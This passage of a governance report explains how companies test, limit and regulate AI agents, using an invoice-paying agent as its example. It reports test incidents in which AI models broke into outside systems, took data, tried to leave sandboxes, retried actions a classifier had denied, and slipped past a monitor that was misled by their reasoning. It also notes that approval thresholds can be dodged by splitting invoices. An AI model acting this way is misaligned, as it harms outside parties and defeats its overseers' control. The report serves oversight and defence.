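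No person sees the payments below the £1,000 threshold, so the agent could pay an old supplier twice, or pay ten times the right sum, without triggering a request. Anyone who knows the threshold can also avoid review by sending five invoices for £840 instead of one for £4,200. When a classifier chooses which actions need approval, nobody reviews the ones it wrongly lets through. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by planting artificial attacks in records of programming work. The classifier at first missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

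Fewer permission requests are better only if the agent still asks about the actions that most need approval. A fixed threshold for single payments is a poor way to identify those actions when the danger lies in what happened earlier in the task.

### Judging an action by the steps before it

In March 2026 Kaptein and colleagues proposed "policies on paths", rules that judge a proposed action in light of the steps already taken. Each rule is a function

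π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1,

which gives the probability that the next action would break the rule. It has four inputs.

- *A* is the agent, with whatever the company has registered about it, such as its owner and purpose.
- *P* is the path so far, meaning every completed step with its type, input and output.
- *s* is the action that the agent now proposes.
- Σ is a record, shared by all the company's agents, of facts that may not appear in any single path.

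The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same number and an auditor can check the result later. Ordinary access control is a special case that returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it is not, ignoring *P*, Σ and the details of the action. Instructions in the prompt make bad paths less likely but cannot stop the agent from taking one, so they do not count as a case of this function.

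The manufacturer could write a rule that returns 1 if the agent proposes to pay an account that has changed since a person last confirmed it, and 0 otherwise. If a forged email led the agent to propose paying a changed account that no one had confirmed, the rule would return 1.

| Proposed step | Access control | Rule on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email with new bank details | Allowed | 0 |
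| Change the account in the supplier record | Allowed | 0 |
| Pay £4,200 to the account on file | Allowed | 1, because nobody has confirmed the new account |

If the agent changes the record on Monday and pays a different invoice on Friday, Friday's path does not contain the change, so the rule works only if the scaffold has saved the change in the shared record, Σ. Kaptein and colleagues use the shared record for a similar problem at a bank. An advisory agent that has seen a confidential deal must not exchange information with an agent on the trading side, but the two can break this rule while each stays within its own permissions.

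Some rules give a graded answer. Suppose the company rates its data from 0 to 5 for sensitivity, and the agent has opened a payroll file rated 4. If it then proposes an email to an outsider, a rule against leaks returns 4/5, or 0.8. To combine several rules, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that the action breaks at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If a second rule returns 0.1, *v* is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The company sets thresholds for *v* that determine whether the action goes ahead or, at higher values, the scaffold asks a person or ends the task. It chooses them to get as much useful work as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed limit. If the only aim were to limit violations, the best policy would be to block every action.

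Rules on paths are a sound idea for dangers that someone can describe in advance, but they cannot detect a harmful sequence that nobody has thought of. They also have practical limits.

The system treats its scores as ratings of severity rather than probabilities, because nobody yet has enough labelled records of agents' work to calibrate them. The formula for *v* also treats the rules as independent, so twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 64%, even if all twenty are triggered by the same harmless fact. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, and two of the three work for Kyvvu, the company whose system they describe.

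Rules about approval also need careful wording. One of their sample rules blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears somewhere in the path. Read literally, this rule would let a clerk's approval of a £20 payment at the start of a task permit any later email or payment in that task. The rule should require a person's approval of the particular action.

The scaffold can enforce a rule only on actions that pass through it. An agent that can write and run code may be able to act outside the scaffold. A company that rents an agent from someone else may see only the logs afterwards, in which case it can use the rule to detect violations but not to prevent them.

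### When agents took access they had not been given

In the summer of 2026 several leading developers disclosed that their models had entered computer systems without authorisation during tests. Anthropic's September assessment of its own four incidents is the most detailed account. Each test was a security exercise in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The prompts wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

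- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, partly because it could reach it. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
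- An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, believing that it was in a copy of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake. In most reruns from points in the same record it carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

Opus 4.7 treated being able to reach something as permission to use it, a mistake that access control makes easy. When Anthropic reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

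Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to explain. In July, Anthropic thought the first three incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. By September, it concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

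OpenAI had disclosed a similar case on 21 July. During testing, its agents broke into the company's internal systems and then into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in at Hugging Face until a week later, and then paused training new models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Meta reported similar behaviour in its tests. In September, The Indian Express reported Google's case under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

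Most of these tests asked a model to attack something, often with its usual safeguards turned off, so they are poor evidence of how often an agent would overstep in routine work such as paying invoices. Anthropic therefore also built simulations of ordinary programming and data work in which the model could not finish without probing or breaching the limits of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. The table compares these simulations with a simulated security exercise that had no permitted solution.

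| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to more often. The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because another AI adjusted each scenario to provoke misbehaviour.

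Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures. They still took severely harmful actions in the security exercise, but only when they stated that they believed the environment was simulated. It was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

Automated checks would have stopped some of the real incidents. Anthropic ran its auto-mode classifier on the records of three of them. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. After a denial, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. Kaptein and colleagues assumed in March that current agents do not plan around the rules that govern them. Retrying falls well short of such planning, but it means that blocking one action may not stop the agent.

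Another Anthropic monitor, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions but missed the research model's incident, which it had caught before only because that model wrote about the harm it had done. A company that uses one model to check another may therefore want to run the check with and without the agent's reasoning.

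### Training a model to ask less

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included exercises in which the task was impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. The second left these exercises out and penalised the model for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs.

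The company now believes that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Because the company changed two things at once, the comparison cannot show how much the penalty for questions mattered. But it does clearly show the commercial pressure, since users notice every needless question and rarely notice that an agent would stop when it should.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its programming agent Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Zeff reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the model would push ahead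 without asking and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help.

Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, according to OpenAI. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The next version got worse, so a deployer cannot assume that an agent which asks for permission at the right moments will still do so after an upgrade, even if the new model is more capable in every other way.

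Exceeding permissions is worse when the agent also misreports what it did. If the agent reports its actions accurately, the company can reverse a payment or change a password. Otherwise, the company first has to discover the problem from its own logs.

### Pursuing the task or gaining power

These cases have two possible explanations. The agents may have pursued their tasks by any available means, including gaining access. Or they may have a general tendency to gain power, since money, logins and control over computers are useful for almost any goal and a model could learn to collect them habitually.

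We would expect an agent that aims only to finish its task to expand its access when something is in the way, and to stop seeking more access once the task is done. We would expect an agent with a general tendency to gain power to also take access the task does not require and keep it for later. It would have reason to hide what it had taken.

Most of the evidence is consistent with agents exceeding their permissions to complete the task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no attempts to evade oversight and no coordination between agents in its four incidents, and some of the models tried to stop. In a document that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring flagged actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. It says these actions also served the user's task rather than an independent goal.

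A likely cause is training that rewards cheating, which can apparently teach a model to take unauthorised access too, without any separate wish for power. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and made the model's exercise impossible to complete honestly. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs.

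The sandbox figures in the table also suggest that models have separate habits of seeking access rather than a single general tendency. If each model had a single tendency, the models that did worst in the security exercise should also have tried hardest to leave the sandbox, but the rank correlation between the two columns is zero across the eight models. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, and the two tests measure different acts.

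Some details fit less well. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The role Claude chose for the billing request also granted far more access than the task needed. A hurried human administrator might well have chosen the same role, because one with full control is sure to work. The access may also not have been for Claude's own use.

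The larger difficulty is that nearly all of these tests put an obstacle between the agent and its goal. Wider access then helps with the task, so both readings predict that the agent will take it. Telling the two readings apart requires a task that the agent can finish with its existing access, and a chance to take more.

Why agents overstep affects which remedies a company can rely on. If they overstep because they are stuck, then clear limits, achievable tasks and an easy way to stop should prevent much of the trouble. Those measures would do little against an agent that collected access for its own sake, and the company would have to depend on restrictions the agent cannot get around. The manufacturer can run its own small version of the missing test by giving the agent a routine invoice in a test copy of its systems, leaving a dummy payroll login in the mailbox, and seeing whether the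 agent uses it.

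## How an organisation tests updates and contains failures

Suppose the provider announces that it will retire the snapshot behind the invoice agent in three months. The manufacturer must move to a newer snapshot and wants to know whether the agent will still pay the right people. Software teams handle this with change control, a routine for adopting changes deliberately and undoing those that go wrong.

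1. The company lists everything the agent depends on: the snapshot, the standing instructions, each tool, the filters, the reasoning budget, the hosting service and the notes in the agent's memory. Without the list, nobody can tell what changed or what to restore.
2. It has the scaffold developer request a dated snapshot instead of an alias, so that a new model normally arrives only when somebody chooses it.
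3. It runs the old and new versions on the same past invoices, in a copy of its systems that cannot send money.
4. It gives the new version a small share of the real work, say 20 of the month's 400 invoices, while the old version handles the rest.
5. It watches for errors, odd payments and changes in how often the agent asks for approval.
6. If something goes wrong, it returns to the old version.

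The test in step 3 is informative only if one thing changes at a time. Teams often rewrite their instructions when they adopt a new model. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise testing the new model with the old instructions first, because otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a fault.

The small release in step 4 mainly limits the damage, and it can miss faults. A version that failed on one invoice in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. Companies can also stage a release by user, tool or system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the government's technology agency did this with AI coding assistants. At first only the agency's own staff could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. The agency then began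 extending them to other parts of government.

Returning to the old version does not recover money the new one has sent. It also leaves in place any supplier records the new version edited and any notes it saved, and the old version will then read them. The company should therefore save a copy of the agent's memory and the supplier records before each release.

### Rules, tests and gates

A provider's release notes are little help in deciding what counts as passing in step 3, because the provider doesn't know what the invoice agent is for. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the deployer write its own three-part standard.

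- A production contract states what the agent must do, with thresholds that somebody can measure. Despite the name, it is an internal document and not an agreement with the provider.
- A set of tests, grouped by risk, checks each requirement separately.
- A compatibility gate compares each group's results with its threshold. If any group falls short, the gate blocks the update until somebody has reviewed it.

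Their example is an assistant that writes code. Database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured data must have the right format every time, and the security tests must find no violations. The manufacturer could set similar requirements.

| Risk | Test invoices | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Supplier's bank details have changed | Agent asks a person every time |
| Wrong sums | Foreign currencies, credit notes, duplicates | 99% correct |
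| Broken process | Any | Every proposed action has a form the scaffold can use |

Grouping matters because an average can improve while the most important group gets worse. Suppose 20 of 400 test invoices have changed bank details. The old version handles all 20 correctly but makes eight mistakes on the others, so it scores 98%. The new version makes no mistakes on the others and scores 99%, but it is much more dangerous because it pays four of the 20 without asking.

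Chishti and colleagues tested their framework with 25 prompts covering login and password code, data checking, and structured output. They entered the prompts by hand in the ordinary web interface for seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. The database and login functions were stable across models, but structured output varied considerably. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in unrequested data. One database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test, then failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change.

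That is weak evidence of a silent change. A model that gets a task right 80% of the time will get it right three times in a row only about half the time, so it could pass one day and fail the next without any update. The web interface does not give fixed version identifiers, so the researchers could not check whether the model had changed. Most of their other comparisons were between models with different names, which customers would expect to differ. They give examples of failures but no failure rates, and they never used the gate to decide on a real update. The trial shows that a person can write such tests and that the tests reveal differences an average might hide, but not how often a gate would stop a bad update or block a good one.

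Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and that they don't know how many runs are enough or how to tell whether a set of prompts covers the work. Requiring zero violations is also less strict than it looks, because a version that passes all 20 tests on invoices with changed bank details could still fail on about 14% of such invoices.

### Counting the invoices that came out differently

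A company can learn more from the same test by comparing the two versions invoice by invoice. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic for this:

*D* = the probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

*x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* produces for it, such as answering, declining or asking a person. In practice, *D* is the share of test requests whose outcome differs between the old and new versions. For the invoice agent, the outcomes might be paying the invoice, rejecting it or asking a clerk. Here is a made-up result for 400 past invoices.

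| | New version pays | New version asks | New version rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version paid | 330 | 9 | 1 |
| Old version asked | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Old version rejected | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Each version paid 340 invoices, asked about 50 and rejected 10, so a monthly summary would show no change. But the two versions handled 25 invoices differently, which makes *D* 25/400, or 6.25%. A clerk can read those 25 in a morning and should start with the ten that the agent used to ask about and now pays.

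Abbas and colleagues point out that a *D* above zero is not a failure in itself, because the new outcomes may be better. *D* also misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the old version paid £4,200 and the new one pays £42,000, both count as "pays". The company can avoid this by counting the payee, the account and the sum as part of the outcome.

The formula also ignores randomness, treating each version as if it always chose the same outcome for the same request. An agent that pays a certain invoice 90% of the time and otherwise asks will disagree with itself in 18% of pairs of runs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The company should therefore run the old version twice and calculate *D* between the two runs. If the result is 5%, most of the 6.25% is probably random variation.

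### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the old version gets 1% of invoices wrong and the company wants to know whether the new one gets 2% wrong. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. This gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. The manufacturer would need almost six months of invoices.

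| Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | About 100 |
| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | About 235,000 |

Running both versions on the same invoices reduces the number of invoices needed. About 800 are enough in the best case, where the new version fails on every invoice the old one failed on and on an equal number of others. Running 100 invoices 23 times each does not replace running 2,300 different ones, because the organisation learns little about kinds of invoice that are not among the 100.

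A difference of one percentage point may not be worth detecting. Suppose a run costs 50p and an ordinary mistake takes £50 of staff time to fix. Testing each version 2,300 times would cost £2,300. The worse version would make four extra mistakes a month, costing £200, so the test would take nearly a year to pay for itself even if it caught the problem. By then the company may be preparing for the next model, because providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to Badagi and colleagues.

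This reasoning works for mistakes with a monetary cost. Abbas and colleagues do not apply it to severe harms, such as the disclosure of sensitive personal data, which they refuse to price. Each severe harm instead has a maximum probability per request, and a system that exceeds this limit is ruled out however much money it saves. They also warn that the operator has an interest in setting lenient limits and in counting only its own losses. The manufacturer, for example, should also count the losses of the packaging supplier that goes unpaid for a month.

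The manufacturer can easily set a limit of one disastrous payment in 10,000, but it cannot afford a test that would confirm payments stay within it. It needs other ways to contain rare and costly failures.

### Limiting the damage when a test misses something

Suppose a silent update on a Friday evening makes the agent start paying invoices twice, and the company last ran its tests that morning. The company's loss depends on what the agent can do over the weekend and how quickly somebody stops it.

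The £10,000 limit on each payment does not cap the total, since the agent could make twenty such payments in a day. A daily limit of £25,000 would cap the loss at £75,000 by Monday morning. IMDA describes a tighter limit at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that uses an agent for payroll. Before each monthly run, the company declares a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authorisation. This approach suits payroll because the company can closely predict the total. Supplier invoices vary more, so their limit has to be looser.

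Delay can make an action reversible. If the agent puts payments in a queue that the bank releases the next working morning, a clerk can cancel Friday's duplicate payments before any money moves. Some work needs no delay. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's collection of cases, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

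On Monday the company has to find every payment the faulty version made. Badagi and colleagues recommend being able to retrieve, for any output, the model version and settings, the exact instructions, the documents the model received and the latest test results. A silent update leaves the recorded version unchanged, so the company also needs accurate timestamps. IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the logs of a failure.

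Someone must also be in charge of the agent and have the authority to switch it off without calling a meeting. At PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, a named role is accountable for each use. The team that built the system watches for model changes and manages updates, so that the staff who use it don't have to. A manufacturer may have only one suitable person, but it should name a deputy to cover weekends.

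The surest way to stop the invoice agent is to cancel its logins at the bank and in the supplier records, because asking the model to stop relies on the part that has just gone wrong. The shutdown procedure should also cover half-finished tasks, since a clerk who takes over needs to know which invoices the agent has already paid. Staff need enough practice to do the work by hand, and IMDA warns that they can lose basic skills as agents take over routine tasks. IMDA also recommends that the system deny an action by default when its approver cannot be reached.

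A contract can give the manufacturer some warning of changes. It could require the scaffold developer to give 30 days' notice before changing the snapshot, the standing instructions or a tool, to report urgent repairs the same day, and to keep the previous version available for a fixed period. The contract should list these changes, because if it requires notice only of "material" changes, the developer decides which ones matter to the manufacturer's invoices. A small customer will probably get such terms more easily from a software firm than from a large model provider, but the developer can pass on only what the provider tells it.

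### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

IMDA's framework is the more useful of the two for a company that buys an agent. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Version 1.5, released on 20 May and updated on 5 June, added advice on managing changes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, and published in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices. The document calls agents "super intelligence" agents but defines them only as a generative model with a scaffold and tools, so the definition would cover the invoice agent.

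| | IMDA, version 1.5 | NIST, NSA and CISA, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Organisations that deploy agents, built or bought | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents; may apply to deployers |
| Updates | A model update triggers a review, and may need a full one | None of the ten headings is about routine updates |
| Limits | Minimum access; fixed limits preferred to instructions | Minimum access; a strict list of permitted network connections where possible |
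| Stopping | Ways to take agents offline; fallback for severe failures | Ways to block or terminate agents quickly; regular drills |
| Records | Logs that nobody can delete | Collect, keep and analyse evidence |
| Responsibility | Divides duties among leaders, product teams, security staff and users | Reporting to affected parties, government and the public |

IMDA sorts changes by risk. A small edit to the instructions may need only a light review, while a change that affects high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately. This is sensible as long as somebody checks that edits that look small also have small effects. The instruction telling Claude Code to write shorter messages looked minor and had passed several weeks of testing. IMDA also advises running tests repeatedly and on varied data, but does not say how many times. Its suggested contract terms cover security,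 performance guarantees and data protection, but not notice of model changes.

The American document gives better guidance on which events to count. It defines a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of doing so. For the manufacturer, this would include a duplicate payment that the daily limit blocked. Near-misses like this are much more common than disasters. The document's definition of an incident covers unauthorised payments but excludes actions that an attacker instructed, so a payment prompted by a forged email would probably count as an ordinary security breach. A company should log both kinds of payment because it loses the money either way.

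More American guidance is coming. NIST has proposed sets of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. An earlier request for information covered rollback, according to MeriTalk, a news site for government technology, and change management, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Neither country's guidance is binding.

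### Old snapshots, small firms and silent changes

Staying on a fixed model snapshot blocks improvements as well as new faults. A company that stayed on Claude Mythos 5 after Mythos 5.1 appeared would have kept a model much more likely than its successor to try to leave its sandbox. For an ordinary upgrade, the manufacturer can finish its tests before switching. If the new version fixes a known danger, it makes more sense to adopt it at once, have a clerk approve every payment for a fortnight, and run the tests in the meantime.

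A company also cannot stay on one snapshot for long. If providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months, the manufacturer will have to move about once a year. It is better off testing a successor when it comes out than when the retirement notice arrives. Badagi and colleagues would treat each move as a separate release and block it until the new model has matched the old one's results on every instruction the system uses.

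The cost of all this is a serious objection for a small firm. Badagi and colleagues argue that undetected failures cost far more than testing, but they work for Thoughtworks, a consultancy with an interest in such projects, and the calculations above suggest that the claim is sometimes false. Their advice on saving money is more useful. They recommend having ordinary code check whatever it can before paying a model or a person to judge the rest, running the expensive tests less often, and spending most on the riskiest tasks. About 100 runs are enough to catch a new version that fails ten times as often as the old one. A scaffold developer with 200 customers could also spread a test of 4,600 runs among them, at 23 runs each. Each customer would then add a few dozen awkward cases of its own, particularly any the agent once got wrong. A firm that cannot manage even that should set up the daily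 limit and the payment queue first, because they also protect it against failures that no affordable test would find.

The hardest objection is that a gate works only when the deployer chooses whether to switch versions. Chishti and colleagues cite the fall in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly, from 52% to 10%, as a change without a new version. But the study behind those figures compared two separately named snapshots, and a gate can stop that kind of change. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 are a better example, because deployers had no new version to refuse.

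All a company can do about such changes is notice them quickly and react. Badagi and colleagues recommend running the tests at least daily. The manufacturer might give its agent 20 test invoices each morning and raise an alarm if it gets two or more wrong. At the usual failure rate of 1%, this would cause a false alarm about once every two months. If the rate jumped to 10%, the alarm would sound on about 61% of mornings, so the company would usually know within two days. At 50p a run, the check costs £10 a day. A rise from 1% to 2% would go unnoticed for weeks, and so would a fault that affected only invoices unlike the 20 in the test.

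The alarm should trigger a safeguard automatically. The scaffold could lower the approval threshold from £1,000 to zero, so that a clerk sees every payment until the agent's owner has found the cause. It could also switch to another model, if the company has tested that one too. A manufacturer that cannot accept even two days' exposure can run its own copy of an open-weights model, which no outside provider can alter. The manufacturer then has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

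## What regulation requires when an AI system changes after release

So far the manufacturer has tested updates to its invoice agent because mistakes cost it money. The law can also require somebody to act when an AI system changes. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on this, and the duties depend more on what a system is for than on how much its behaviour has changed.

### What the Act counts as high-risk

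Under the Act, the invoice agent's scaffold developer is a system provider, and the manufacturer is a deployer. The manufacturer pays its bills in pounds, but AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* notes that the Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use a system's output within the EU. Suppose the agent also pays the bills of a branch in Dublin.

Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products, such as AI for robot-assisted surgery, and systems intended for certain listed uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The provider must manage the system's risks, document it, make it accurate and robust, and allow people to oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements.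 For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself.

These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in a 2026 amendment to the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October. Other parts of the Act already apply, and EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

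A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk, however much money it moves.

A general office agent is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent ranking job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

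### Substantial modifications and planned changes

A change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Similarly, the high-risk duties generally apply to systems already on the market before the cut-off date only once their design changes significantly.

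*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces this test to EU product safety law. As a rule of thumb, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

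A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. Under the Act, if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. Schnurr observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. An assessment that allows for "replacement of the model by a newer version" might cover years of updates, although changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

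Even a well-planned change to one system can cause problems in another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to score each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a documented plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested. The alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

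### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under *Article 25*, as the European Commission publishes it, a deployer or other third party takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

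The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A scaffold developer can therefore avoid the duty by including one clear sentence, and a small deployer should check for that sentence before putting an agent to a new use.

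Some deployers of high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. They must update this assessment if relevant elements change while they use the system (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Changes to the model itself

Companies that develop general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep their technical documentation up to date and make information available to companies that build on the model. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do this.

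A company that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to believe this justification no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

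These rules do little to help the manufacturer. The full reports go to the AI Office, and an update that causes an agent to stop checking bank details does not create a systemic risk. The provider also decides, at least initially, whether its own justification still holds.

A company that retrains somebody else's model can become a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the Act does not say how much retraining creates a new model, so the Commission proposed a threshold in guidelines of more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Computation is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Teaching a model to read one company's invoices would fall far below the threshold, even if it also removed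 a refusal, as the retraining in Irregular's experiment did.

### Three changes to the invoice agent

Suppose three changes happen in one month. The model provider points the alias at new weights. The scaffold developer rewrites the system prompt to shorten the agent's messages. The manufacturer then gives the agent a new tool that reads personnel records, so that it can send each query to the right clerk. The table shows how the rules in force from December 2027 would apply to these changes.

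| Change | Invoice agent as sold | The same agent if it were already high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Model provider updates its documentation, and perhaps its risk report | New assessment if the change affects compliance and was not planned; unclear who must do it |
| New system prompt | No new duty | Same test, applied to the scaffold developer |
| New tool | No new duty while the agent only pays invoices | Same test; if the change is substantial, the manufacturer becomes the provider |

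Responsibility is hardest to assign for the new weights. Schnurr considers a vendor that changes a recruitment system's accuracy by swapping its model, and concludes that responsibility depends on what the first assessment anticipated. With an alias, however, the model provider makes the change, not the scaffold developer. Article 25 applies to any "other third-party" that substantially modifies a high-risk system. Read literally, this could make a model provider responsible for every high-risk system that uses its alias, which lawmakers probably did not intend. On the other reading, the scaffold developer must reassess its system because of a change it may not know about. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access but does not mention notice of updates, so the developer should require notice in the contract.

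Even a seemingly trivial prompt edit, such as an instruction to write shorter messages, can lead to a wrong payment, as in the earlier example of the changed bank details. If the agent were high-risk, the need for a new assessment would depend on whether the edit affected compliance, and the developer might have to run much of the assessment to find out. Schnurr suggests that regulators publish lists of changes that do and do not require a new assessment, as they have for medical software. His own list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

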